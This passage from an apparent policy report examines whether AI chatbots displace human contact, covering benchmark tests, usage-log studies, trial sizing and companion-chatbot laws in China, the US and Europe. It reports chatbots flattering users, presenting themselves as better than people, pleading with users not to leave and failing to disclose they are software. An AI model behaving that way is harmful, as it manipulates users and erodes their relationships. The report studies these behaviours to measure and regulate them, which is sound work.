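| Microsoft | "Who are the non-customer stakeholders?" and "How could tech harm them?" | Could reveal the classmate, if somebody on the team thinks of her |

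The two European questions concern users' bond with the software, so they suit companion apps better than study assistants. Even for companion apps, reminding users that the software is a machine may achieve little. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues knew they were talking to a chatbot, and the warm versions still left them sadder when the conversations ended. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, nonetheless recommends "informing and educating users and affected persons" as the way to reduce the risk of emotional attachment.

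BS 8611 is broader. The British Standards Institution (BSI, 2023) describes the current edition as covering psychological and social hazards as well as physical ones, and BSI's *New robot standard addresses ethical hazards of automation* mentions over-dependence on robots. But if a robot replaces a care home's cleaner, "loss of employment" covers only the harm to her, and the assessor would have to add the loss of contact for residents who used to talk to her.

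*EHAZOP* (2024) describes a way to find hazards that nobody has listed. Participants considered one function of Ari, an assistive robot, using prompts such as "more" and "opposite". When they applied "more" to Ari's social function, they identified seven hazards, including that the user might come to prefer the robot to other people. The university could use the same exercise to consider what happens if students take every question to the assistant, or start telling it about their evenings.

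Microsoft's guidance is the most useful of these for displacement, because it covers people who are not customers. It suggests describing each harm by naming a feature, a use and the person who could suffer. For the assistant, a team might write that classmates could have fewer conversations if students use instant answers for homework. A Microsoft template for impact assessments also lists benefits beside harms for each group, so fewer emails for the lecturer would appear next to fewer conversations for the classmate. Microsoft's *Harms modeling* has the team rate each harm for severity, scale, probability and frequency, though these ratings are only guesses until somebody collects data.

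Under IEEE 7010, which the engineering association IEEE published in 2020, developers choose indicators of well-being, collect data from users and other people the system affects, and repeat the process as the product changes. But a team that chose life satisfaction as its only indicator would learn nothing about users' contact with other people.

### Choosing the measures

The university's list of contacts should determine what it measures. The most direct measure is how often students talk to each other about their work. A time-use diary would also show whether they make up for lost conversations elsewhere, and a loneliness scale would show how they feel about the result. These measures can diverge:

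| Talk about coursework | Total time with people | Loneliness | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Steady | Steady | Students meet for other reasons instead |
| Falls | Falls | Steady | Students have lost contact but do not feel lonelier |
| Falls | Falls | Falls | The assistant may comfort students while they see less of each other |
| Steady | Falls | Rises | The loss probably comes from something other than study questions |

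The university should choose one main measure in advance. If it tested four unrelated measures at the usual 5% threshold, an assistant with no effect would have about a 19% chance of appearing to change at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁴). A team that chose its measure afterwards could also pick whichever result it liked, and the answer can easily depend on that choice, as Folk and Dunn's two measures of loneliness show. Total time with people is a sensible main measure for the study assistant, because a student who talks with others less about homework and more about football has not lost company.

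Standard scales need some adapting. On the Lubben scale, for instance, the university should tell students not to count chatbots as friends. It could also ask each student to name three people they often talk to, and survey those people with their consent. The university could then compare their answers with the student's and see whether friends who don't use the assistant are losing contact too.

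### Testing the model without users

The cheapest way to test a chatbot is to send it a fixed set of messages and have another model classify the replies, which requires no participants. In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) began with 53 detailed Reddit posts about AI companionship. They derived 31 themes from the posts, such as giving the chatbot a name or preferring it to people, and had three models write messages on each theme. The finished test has 368 messages.

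A reply is labelled "isolation" if the chatbot presents itself as better than people, and "redirect to human" if it encourages the user to seek support from others. Other labels cover flattery, humanlike claims, attempts to prolong the conversation and admissions of the software's limits. Kaffee and colleagues tested four models from 2025. All four encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries, but isolation was the rarest of the unwanted behaviours and was usually mild.

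The results also varied with the topic of conversation, which a single overall score would have hidden. When users talked about love or friendship, Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to point them towards other people, but it set fewer boundaries than OpenAI's o3-mini when they disclosed problems such as anxiety or grief.

*EUDAIMONIA* uses 969 opening messages taken or adapted from real ChatGPT conversations. For each one, a judge model checks whether the reply breaks any of the rules that the message could lead a chatbot to break. Across 26 models, replies broke the rule against replacing human relationships in 63% of the relevant checks. Grok 4.7, from September 2026, did best overall, failing 13.8% of all checks, compared with 19.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 28.6% for Claude Opus 5.5.

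These percentages are useful for comparing models, but they overstate how often students would meet such replies, because the researchers selected messages that had already led older models to break a rule. The researchers also define replacing relationships broadly. Their definition includes a chatbot presenting itself as able to comfort someone in distress, which might help a student who has nobody to call.

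Tests with a single message can miss behaviour that develops over time. *EUDAIMONIA* therefore includes 229 longer conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply was acceptable and a later one was not. Grok 4.7 broke at least one rule in 39% of them, compared with 32% of the opening messages. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from sixth place to fourteenth, so a good first reply does not reliably predict good later ones. But the user's messages are fixed, and were written in response to ChatGPT rather than the model being tested.

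A simulated user can respond to the model under test. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) uses invented personas that disclose personal matters to the model, and applies the INTIMA labels to each reply. Three judge models vote on every label, and all three disagreed in only about 1.6% of cases. The judges may still agree on a wrong label because models can make the same mistakes. A simulated user also may not become attached or bored as a person would.

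Outsiders can run simpler tests with only an account. A law clinic at Sciences Po tried out Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI for BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026).

None of these tests can show what happens to a user's friendships, because they involve no real users. A reply that recommends calling a friend scores well whether or not a real student would make the call. The tests are a good way to reject a bad companion product before anyone uses it, but they cannot detect when a good tool displaces human contact. A study assistant could pass every test and still reduce contact just by giving quick, accurate answers.

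### What usage logs can show

Companies also have records of how real people use their products. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed over 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. They wrote 25 classifiers, which instruct a language model to answer questions such as whether a conversation suggests loneliness or whether the chatbot used a pet name. The software kept only the answers.

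Most people rarely triggered the classifiers, even in a group of about 6,000 selected for their heavy use of ChatGPT's voice mode. For most classifiers, only the top tenth of these users triggered them regularly, and a few people triggered some of them in more than half of their conversations. Logs are therefore good for finding the small group a company should study more closely, while a survey of a few hundred typical users might include almost none of them.

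Logs show what people do much better than they show why. Most of the classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as typed ones, probably because people who want an emotional conversation choose to speak. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, which randomly assigned who used voice, Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that voice makes people more emotional. A company that had only the logs might have redesigned the wrong feature.

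*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) looks for more specific signs in conversations with AI companions, such as treating the chatbot as a genuine companion or depending on it emotionally. Better signs would help a company find people at risk, but logs would still cover only the user's relationship with the chatbot. If a student who used to write to the assistant every evening stops, she may have joined a choir or switched to another chatbot, and the logs wouldn't show which. Phang and colleagues leave open how to measure the effects on users' relationships with other people.

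### How many people a trial needs

To find out whether the assistant changes contact, the university has to give it to some students and not others. The trial by Zhao and colleagues is a good model because it measured both contact and loneliness, and followed participants afterwards. The number of people needed depends on how small an effect the university wants to detect:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 16 ÷ d²

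Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning a real effect of size d has an 80% chance of being statistically significant.

| Effect to detect (SD) | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 |
| 0.3 | 178 |
| 0.2 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. The formula assumes two groups of equal size with equally varied scores, one measurement per person, participants who do not influence each other, and no dropout.

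The trial needs fewer students if the university also surveys them beforehand, because it can then adjust for differences that were already there. This multiplies the number needed by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between students' first and last scores. With Russell's correlation of 0.73 for loneliness over a year, the trial would need about 750 people per group instead of 1,600. Further surveys during the trial can reduce the number again.

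Friends who influence each other push the numbers back up. Assigning students one by one would hide any loss that spreads to friends without the assistant, so the university could assign whole halls of residence instead. Students in the same hall resemble each other, so each adds less information:

increase in numbers = 1 + (students per hall − 1) × share of variation that lies between halls

With 50 students per hall and 2% of the variation between halls, the university needs 1.98 times as many people, or about 1,500 per group. If a quarter drop out, it has to start with about 2,000 per group, or 80 halls in total. A university of 20,000 could run a trial this large by giving half of the halls the assistant a year before the rest. The trial would still miss losses among friends who live in different halls.

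### What a small effect means, and when to act on it

Whether 0.1 SD is worth detecting depends on how many people it affects. Suppose that 20% of users score above a cut-off for loneliness, and that the product lowers everyone's loneliness by 0.1 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, the cut-off is 0.84 SD above the average before the change and 0.94 SD above it afterwards. The share of users above the cut-off falls to about 17.3%, which is about 27,000 fewer people per million users.

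This calculation assumes that everybody's score moves by the same amount. It also doesn't measure how much better off each person is, since someone whose score drops from just above the cut-off to just below it will hardly notice.

A rule for changing the product should not depend only on whether the trial finds a significant loss, because a company could then pass by running a trial too small to find one. A better rule is to redesign the assistant unless the trial rules out a loss of more than a set amount. If the university sets that amount at 0.1 SD of time with people, and the trial finds no difference at all, the number of participants decides the outcome:

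| People per group | Range of effects that fit the result (SD) | Rules out a loss of 0.1 SD? |
|---|---|---|
| 178 | −0.21 to +0.21 | no |
| 1,600 | −0.07 to +0.07 | yes |

The choice of 0.1 SD is a value judgement, but it is smaller than the changes of 0.15 and 0.18 SD that Zhao and colleagues found in how often people interacted and met, so the rule would catch an effect of that size. The university should also write down what it will do if the assistant fails, such as delaying the release or switching to the version that classmates share. Otherwise it may respond to a bad result by ordering another study.

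### After release

*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) lists signs of unhealthy attachment for companies to monitor: "increasing interaction frequency, declining human social engagement, distress signals during system unavailability". A company can find the first and last in its logs, but it has to ask people whether they are seeing less of each other. The university could ask a new random sample of students the same few questions about contact every term, and pay them to answer so that busy students reply too. Keeping a few halls on the old arrangement for another year would help it distinguish the assistant's effect from the effects of a cold winter or a new timetable.

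Updates are another reason to keep testing, because they can change a chatbot's personality without changing its name. Li and colleagues recommend repeated audits and public logs of changes that affect safety. In the *EUDAIMONIA* results, Claude Opus 5.5 broke slightly fewer rules overall than Claude Opus 4.7, but its rate of failing to disclose that it was an AI was 16 percentage points higher, which a company would miss if it checked only the total.

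### Mistakes that can hide a loss

The easiest mistake is to treat use as a benefit, since companies already measure it. Li and colleagues report that the makers of XiaoIce, a companion chatbot that has reached more than 660 million users, track the number of turns in each conversation. A user who cancels dinner with friends to keep talking would improve that measure. User satisfaction is little better as a guide, because people may like a chatbot that makes their friends seem less satisfying.

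Products meant to reduce isolation can have the same problem. *A scoping review on human-centered design approaches and considerations*, by Probst, Ratcliffe and colleagues, covers 98 papers on new technology for lonely or isolated older people. Only 12 described a user-centred design process. Evaluations in those 12 papers often covered usability, usefulness or how often people used each feature, but an older person may find a tablet easy to use and still have nobody to call on it. Some evaluations also measured loneliness or closeness to carers.

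Measuring loneliness but not contact with other people can also mislead. In the month-long ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, participants' loneliness and their contact with other people both fell. Whatever the cause, a company that asked only about loneliness would have seen the improvement and missed the drop in contact.

An average can also hide serious harm to a minority. Suppose a product lowers loneliness by 0.1 SD in 90% of users and raises it by 0.9 SD in the other 10%. The average change is zero, but if 20% of the harmed users were above the cut-off for loneliness before, about 52% would be above it afterwards. The university should therefore decide in advance which students to examine separately, such as those who arrive knowing nobody. If they make up a tenth of the students, a trial with 1,600 people per group will include only about 160 of them in each, enough to detect an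 effect of roughly 0.32 SD. To detect a smaller effect, the university would have to recruit more of them.

Selecting lonely people for a trial without a comparison group creates a different error. Anyone who joins during an unusually bad week will probably feel better a month later, whatever the product does. In the ChatGPT trial, participants who socialised least at the start tended to socialise more by the end, and those who socialised most tended to socialise less. Phang and colleagues suggest that scores may simply have drifted back towards each person's usual level.

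They also warn that 28 days may be too short for meaningful changes to appear. A student can go a month without seeing a friend and not harm the friendship, so a trial of the study assistant should last at least an academic year. But longer trials lose more people, and only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited for this 28-day trial finished it. If 100 students in a group of 1,000 each lose five hours of company a week and the rest lose none, the average loss is 30 minutes. If half of those 100 stop answering surveys and everyone else stays, the university will record an average loss of only 16 minutes.

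## Requirements that limit attachment and heavy use

Since 2025, China, New York, California and at least nine other American states have passed rules for chatbots that people may become attached to, without waiting for trials of this kind. Most of the rules draw on the same few requirements: companies must remind users that they are talking to software, suggest breaks, let people leave without pleading with them to stay, tone down affection and flattery, or keep children away from some products. Several companies have adopted similar measures on their own.

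### China's ban on replacing social contact

China's rules come closest to treating the loss of human contact as a harm in itself. The Cyberspace Administration of China (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) published a draft on 27 December 2025. Article 9 of the draft barred providers from designing services to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or draw them into addiction and dependence. Singer and Sheehan (2026) called the draft a significant expansion of Chinese AI policy, which began with controls on online content.

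The regulator and four other departments issued the final version on 10 April 2026, according to Macau Post Daily's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026), and it took effect on 15 July. A Japanese law firm has translated it in full in シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The ban survived, but much around it changed:

| Subject | Draft | Final version |
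|---|---|---|
| Replacing social interaction | Banned as a design goal | Banned as a service goal |
| Damage to relationships | No services that damage relationships between people | No excessive pandering that induces dependence or addiction and damages users' real relationships |
| Two hours of continuous use | A prompt to pause | A reminder to watch the time, repeated every two hours |
| Leaving | Companion services may not obstruct it | No covered service may obstruct it, for instance by carrying on the conversation |
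| Children | Companionship with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives, and a guardian's consent for other services under 14 |
| Older people | No imitation of their relatives | No such ban |
| Fines | None of its own | Up to 200,000 yuan |

The ban on goals would cover a company that set out to make friends unnecessary, but not displacement or a company that kept whichever replies led to longer sessions, because neither requires an intention to isolate anyone. Regulators could look for evidence of a goal in the figures a company tracks. Paying staff bonuses for longer conversations, for example, would strongly suggest that the company meant users to become dependent.

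The rule on relationships deals with effects, but it is narrower than the draft. As worded, it seems to be broken only if a provider panders to users, makes them dependent and damages their relationships. An app that didn't flatter its users might be lawful even if it led them to drop their friends.

Providers must assess the safety of a service when they launch it, when new technology changes it significantly, and when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. They send the results to the provincial regulator. According to シティユーワ法律事務所, the assessment has to cover the number of users, their ages, how long they use the service, complaints, and the handling of emergencies. The list does not mention how much contact users have with other people, so a regulator could receive a complete report and still not know whether anyone's relationships had suffered.

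The rules apply to services that imitate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction. They exempt work assistants, educational tools and customer service that do not offer such interaction. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, giving up ChatGPT led people to meet more often, but a Chinese product used in the same way would probably be exempt. A general assistant that comforts some of its users every night is harder to classify. Chinese legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the definitions as unclear in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*.

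The draft rules would have banned services from imitating an older user's relatives, such as a widow's late husband. The final version drops that ban, encourages companionship services for older people, and asks providers to give them guidance and prominent warnings. The change may suit a widow who has nobody left. But the rules no longer stop a company from imitating a living son, who might visit less if he thought the imitation kept her company.

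Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can warn a provider, order corrections and suspend new registrations. If the provider refuses or the violation is serious, they can shut the service down and fine the provider 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine can rise to 200,000 yuan, roughly $30,000, when someone's life or health has suffered. A large company could easily afford that, so a shutdown is the greater threat. App stores must also check that a service has completed its safety assessment.

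### What the American and European laws cover

New York passed the first of the American laws discussed here in May 2025, and it took effect on 5 November, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). California's followed in January 2026. New York's second law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, is much stricter but protects only minors.

| Law | Products covered | Penalty |
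|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | Chatbots that simulate a relationship, remember the user, ask unprompted emotional questions and keep up a personal dialogue | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California, SB 243 | Chatbots able to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, to anyone injured |
| New York, 2026 | Almost any generative chatbot that holds a conversation | Up to $25,000 per violation |

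The exemptions determine whether these laws cover the products people use most. The first New York law, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. OpenAI could argue that this describes ChatGPT, although most people who turn to AI for company use general-purpose products like it.

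The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) exempts a bot only if people use it solely for purposes such as productivity or customer service, so ChatGPT would be less likely to qualify. The New York State Senate's later bill, *S. 9051--B* (2026), closes most of the loophole by exempting a customer-service bot or research tool only if it cannot respond on other topics.

New York leaves enforcement to the attorney general, while California lets injured users sue. A lonely sixteen-year-old who never received a break reminder would have to show that the missing reminder injured her, which would be difficult. From July 2027, California will also require annual reports from companies, which will include the number of referrals to crisis services but nothing on attachment or isolation.

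Federal law may weaken or replace these rules. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* describes an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, partly on free-speech grounds. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for minors, require companies to verify users' ages, and have chatbots disclose every thirty minutes that they are not human.

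Older laws can also be used against chatbots. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults in breach of consumer protection law, as ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reported.

The European Union has no law specific to AI companions. Its AI Act requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. It also bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. A tactic that keeps someone in a chat for another minute would hardly meet that standard, though years of such tactics might. The European Commission's planned Digital Fairness Act could set a lower standard, since the public consultation on it covered addictive design and manipulative interfaces.

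### Reminders that the user is talking to software

A reminder can correct the false belief that a person is typing, and it could help a child who is unsure. Alex Bores, who sponsored the first New York law, also wanted reminders to help people who know a chatbot is software. He argued in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025) that even they "start to treat it like it is a human", and that an interruption can stop an attachment from forming.

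MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) compares how often state laws require a reminder:

| Frequency | States |
|---|---|
| Every three hours for all users | Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
| Every three hours for minors only | California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |
| Every three hours for adults, every hour for minors | Connecticut, Washington |

Several of these laws are not yet in force. Oregon's and Washington's take effect in January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), and Idaho's and Nebraska's take effect in July 2027, according to WashU Law.

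Few conversations last long enough to trigger a three-hour reminder. The Cleverbot conversations in which people mentioned loneliness typically lasted 23 minutes. Somebody who talks to a companion for ninety minutes every evening spends more than ten hours a week with it and never gets the reminder. New York's law also requires a notice at the start of a conversation, but no more than once a day, so this person would see it about 365 times a year and probably stop reading it. California's law doesn't require a notice for adults who aren't misled into thinking the chatbot is human.

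There is little evidence that knowing they are talking to a chatbot prevents people from becoming attached to it. People who knew still grew attached in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, and still found the chatbot comforting in the fifteen-minute experiment by De Freitas and colleagues.

Neither study tested repeated reminders, so they might still do some good. They might also harm a user who has just told a chatbot that he has nobody to talk to, because the reminder would confirm it. A better reminder might suggest someone he could call, although nobody has shown that this would work either.

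### Break reminders and time limits

Break reminders should reduce heavy use, and with it the displacement of human contact. California requires a reminder every three hours for users the company knows to be minors. China requires one every two hours for all users. Under China's draft rule, companies would have had to tell users to pause, but the final version only requires them to remind users to pay attention to the time. OpenAI added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025, though no law required it to.

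Time limits end a session, unlike reminders, which users can dismiss with a tap. California's SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, requires time limits for minors. Its sponsors named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. According to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, time limits, blocked notifications and restrictions on memory will apply by default, and only a parent can change these settings. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law.

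A limit on one product may send people to another, as happened when people gave up Facebook. A boy who reaches the limit on a companion app could open a video feed instead, in which case the limit would reduce his attachment to the chatbot without increasing his contact with people.

Hours may also be the wrong thing to limit. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, participants who had used AI for the most time each day gained no more from giving it up than the others did. If an assistant reduces contact by answering questions that people would have asked each other, a limit of an hour a day would still allow dozens of those questions. Time limits make more sense for a companion that people use for whole evenings.

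A strict limit could also cut someone off in the middle of a crisis. Adam's Law separately requires in-app referrals to mental health services, and notice to a parent when there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm. A company should let a user in crisis continue the conversation past the limit until other help is available.

### Leaving without pleading or guilt

The evidence is stronger for rules on how apps respond when users say goodbye than for rules on reminders, because experiments by De Freitas and colleagues showed that manipulative replies to a goodbye keep users talking longer. The example of Flourish also suggests that a company can do without such replies.

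China's rule fits these tactics closely. When a user asks to leave by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword, the provider must stop promptly and may not prolong the exchange. It is less clear whether "I should get to bed" counts as a keyword. If it doesn't, a chatbot could keep pleading with users to stay until they close the window or use a recognized keyword. A provider could avoid the problem by treating any clear goodbye as a request to leave.

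American rules address the same behaviour less directly. New York's 2026 law bars chatbots from making emotional appeals to minors, which should cover a message such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" Washington's law restricts "manipulative engagement techniques" for minors. IAPP's *A view from DC* gives as examples building a romantic bond and asking for gifts or purchases, supposedly to keep the relationship going.

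A hint that there is "one more thing" to say is not obviously an emotional appeal, and a law that covers only appeals to guilt would leave it out. Yet this tactic most needs a rule, because companies have little commercial reason to drop it themselves.

An early version of California's SB 243 was broader. According to the state's Senate Judiciary Committee, it required reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as a slot machine does. Legislators left this requirement out of the final law. It might have covered the hint, but it could also have made companies wary of letting chatbots ask useful follow-up questions.

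Even a perfect exit rule would have only a modest effect on human contact, because the delays it would prevent are short. The rule mainly protects people's ability to act on decisions they have already made, and that is enough to justify it.

### Less affection, flattery and memory

New York's 2026 law goes furthest in regulating how a chatbot talks. With minors, it may not:

- suggest that it is human, alive or able to feel emotions;
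- imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user;
- present its output as personal opinion, or flatter the user;
- ask unprompted questions about feelings;
- use personal or health information that the user disclosed more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session;
- encourage users to keep secrets, isolate themselves or avoid seeking help.

The New York State Senate text also bans sexual material, the promotion of self-harm and other dangers, and lets the attorney general ban additional features that simulate companionship.

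Other states' laws are less detailed. Oregon requires companies to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. Adam's Law makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against excessive praise and against manipulative replies that foster reliance and isolation from friends and family.

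Of these bans, the ban on flattery has the best support from trials, because of the drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found, but its benefit would probably be small.

Cutting warmth should reduce attachment. It did so in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, but it did not improve social health. Memory made little difference to most outcomes in that trial, so there is almost no support there for the twelve-hour limit on memory. All of this evidence comes from adults, while the New York law is for minors, who may react more strongly.

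The memory rule could do harm. If a girl tells a chatbot on Monday that she has stopped eating and asks it for a diet on Tuesday, the law, read literally, would prevent the chatbot from taking Monday's conversation into account. Other bans are also very broad. A chatbot that plays a talking dragon in a child's story is presenting itself as a living character, and one that prefers the second draft of an essay may be offering a personal opinion. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A cautious company might make its chatbot useless to children or exclude them.

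Developers can draw finer distinctions than legislators because they can test a model's replies and adjust them. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would include emotional reliance in its standard safety tests for new models. It estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, a rate that would equal 1.8 million people at the 1.2 billion weekly users it now reports. OpenAI's published model rules also discourage language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance.

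Anthropic's published principles for its model Claude similarly allow it to give emotional support to someone who relies on it for that, while helping the person find other sources of support. Anthropic also wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, because people return to such a friend when they benefit from the friendship, not because they feel compelled to.

These commitments fit the evidence better than a ban on all warmth would, because they leave room for comfort. They are voluntary, and companies mostly check whether they meet them by grading replies. To find out whether the policy protects relationships, OpenAI or Anthropic would have to ask users about their contact with other people before and after a change.

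### Age limits and age checks

Age limits are based on the idea that adolescents are still learning how to form relationships, and the objection that limits are paternalistic largely doesn't apply to this age group. China bans virtual partners and relatives for everyone under 18. In the United States, Character.AI introduced a limit before any law required it to. It announced in October 2025 that users under 18 would lose access to open-ended conversations with its characters on 25 November but could still use other features.

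An age limit works only if the company knows how old its users are. Asking them is not enough, so the company has to check adults as well as children. Under New York's 2026 law, a chatbot may use the prohibited features only with people whom an age check has found to be adults. Users may declare that they are minors but not that they are adults, so an adult who refuses the check will get the children's version.

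The law tries to limit the loss of privacy. Companies must offer more than one way to check age, including at least one that does not rely on government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. They must delete the information immediately after the check. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) also describes this requirement. California's approach is better for privacy because it needs less information. Under an earlier state law, the company receives a signal with the user's age bracket and needs no document from the user. However, the signal is wrong if someone entered the wrong age.

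A company that estimates age from faces or writing style will make mistakes. Suppose a service has a million adult users and 100,000 minors, and its age check misclassifies 5% of adults and 10% of minors. It would wrongly restrict 50,000 adults and treat 10,000 minors as adults. The adults could correct the mistake by showing identification, but people who confide in a chatbot may be especially reluctant to attach their name to the account.

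Age is also a crude guide to who needs protection. A sociable boy of seventeen may be at less risk than a man of thirty who has just lost his wife. 董 and 汪 make a similar point about China's rules and propose taking mental condition into account. That would protect more of the people who need it, but a company would have to infer its users' mental health from their conversations, which is far more intrusive than checking their age.

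Excluding children from social media can also reduce their contact with other people. Newsom also signed a law that requires social media companies either to remove features such as infinite scroll and autoplay for users under 16 or to keep those users off the platform. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the law defines addictive features so broadly that it amounts to a ban, Lecher reported. In the Norwegian study by Steinsbekk and colleagues, children who used social media more than usual tended to see more of their friends later. A ban on virtual girlfriends has no comparable drawback, because a virtual girlfriend does not put a child in touch with other people.

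### When a companion suddenly disappears

Limits can hurt the people they are meant to protect. Replika users expected to mourn the loss of their chatbot, and when Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, many described the change as if they had lost a partner. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model some people had grown fond of. Users protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days.

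A legal deadline can cause the same shock. When New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, a fifteen-year-old's chatbot will have to stop claiming to care about her and stop using what she told it the week before. She may experience this as rejection, particularly if she had no one else to confide in. Her distress is a reason to plan how the relationship ends, but not to let it continue, since the distress will probably be worse after another year.

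China's rules require providers to notify users before ending a service, or to announce the ending promptly if they cannot give advance notice. Character.AI went further and phased out open-ended chat for minors over about four weeks, starting with a limit of two hours a day and then lowering it. A gradual ending gives people time to find other company, but they may use that time to find another chatbot. A company that has to withdraw a feature could learn which effect is stronger by randomly assigning users to a shorter or longer phase-out and asking both groups how they feel and whom they have seen.

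## Requirements that keep people in contact with people

Limiting software use frees up people's time but doesn't provide them with company. Other requirements address human contact directly. Some oblige an organisation to keep a person available alongside its software, while others call for products that help users reach people they know or could get to know.

### A right to human contact

*Human rights in the robot age* (Van Est and Gerritsen, 2017) proposes a new human right, the "right to meaningful human contact", wherever contact plays a central role, as in raising children or caring for older people. The report was written by the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch body that studies the social effects of technology, to advise the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. The proposal draws on the debate over armed drones,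 in which hundreds of experts had called for "meaningful human control" of weapons.

Their legal argument starts from the existing right to respect for family life, which they take to include forming relationships with other people. A care-home resident who sees only machines all day still legally has that right but has nobody to exercise it with. They also point to prisons, where a Council of Europe official said technology should facilitate human contact, not replace it. The comparison fits people who cannot leave, such as bedridden residents, well.

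Van Est and Gerritsen did not specify how much contact the right would guarantee or in which settings. They asked the Council of Europe to clarify this and to prepare a convention on human rights in the robot age.

In *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights* (2017), the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe unanimously adopted a narrower proposal for guidelines on new rights, including a right for older and disabled people in care "to choose to have human contact rather than a robot". This right leaves out children and protects the choice of human contact rather than the contact itself.

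A requirement to offer a choice is easier to check, since a home either offers one or does not, but it is also easier to make meaningless. A home could offer a robot at eight in the morning or a carer at eleven, as David Byrne's local shop offered a till or a long queue. A resident with advanced dementia may be unable to ask for a person. She would be better protected if human care were the default and the home had to justify using a robot.

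Neither version became law. Assembly recommendations do not bind governments. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers (2017), which represents those governments, began its reply by praising the "unprecedented benefits" of the technology. A Council of Europe human rights committee said only that it "could take into consideration" the Assembly's concerns when it turned to older people's rights in 2018. The Council of Europe adopted a convention on AI in May 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*, but it is a general treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law and includes no right to human contact.

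### Laws on reaching a human

EU consumer law has gone further with Directive 2023/2673, which covers financial services sold at a distance, such as a loan taken out online. If the seller uses online tools such as chatbots, customers have a right to "human intervention" before they sign. They keep that right afterwards in justified cases, for example when they renew the contract or run into serious difficulty. The help must be in the same language as the contract information, and should be free and available during business hours. In a dispute, the seller has to prove that it gave adequate explanations.

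The directive has applied through national laws since 19 June 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023). Ireland's law lets financial services customers ask for a person instead of an AI chatbot, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026).

Spain's Law 10/2025 (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025) applies to water, energy, transport and postal companies of any size, and to other consumer businesses above any one of three thresholds, such as 250 employees or a turnover of €50 million. These companies may not make automated customer service the only option. Customers can ask for a person at any point in a call or chat, and that person must reply in real time and say who they are. A dissatisfied customer can then ask for a supervisor, and the company may not hang up because the wait has been long. Companies have until 28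 December 2026 to comply (Salvador, 2026, *Cuenta atrás para adaptarse a la Ley de Servicios de Atención*).

The Spanish law also requires companies to answer 95% of requests for a person in under three minutes "on average", which oddly combines a percentage with an average. A company complies if 95 of every 100 customers wait two minutes and the other five wait an hour. But regulators can check the target, and most of these companies must pay an accredited auditor every year to confirm that their measurements are accurate to within 5%.

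The same law tightened the separate rules for Spanish banks. Banks may not rely on answering machines alone, and must take account of customers' age, disability, digital skills and place of residence. But they can provide the service in person, by phone or online, so a bank could still close the local branch that a man visits every Friday. Legislators acknowledge in the law's preamble that many Spanish municipalities have no bank branch.

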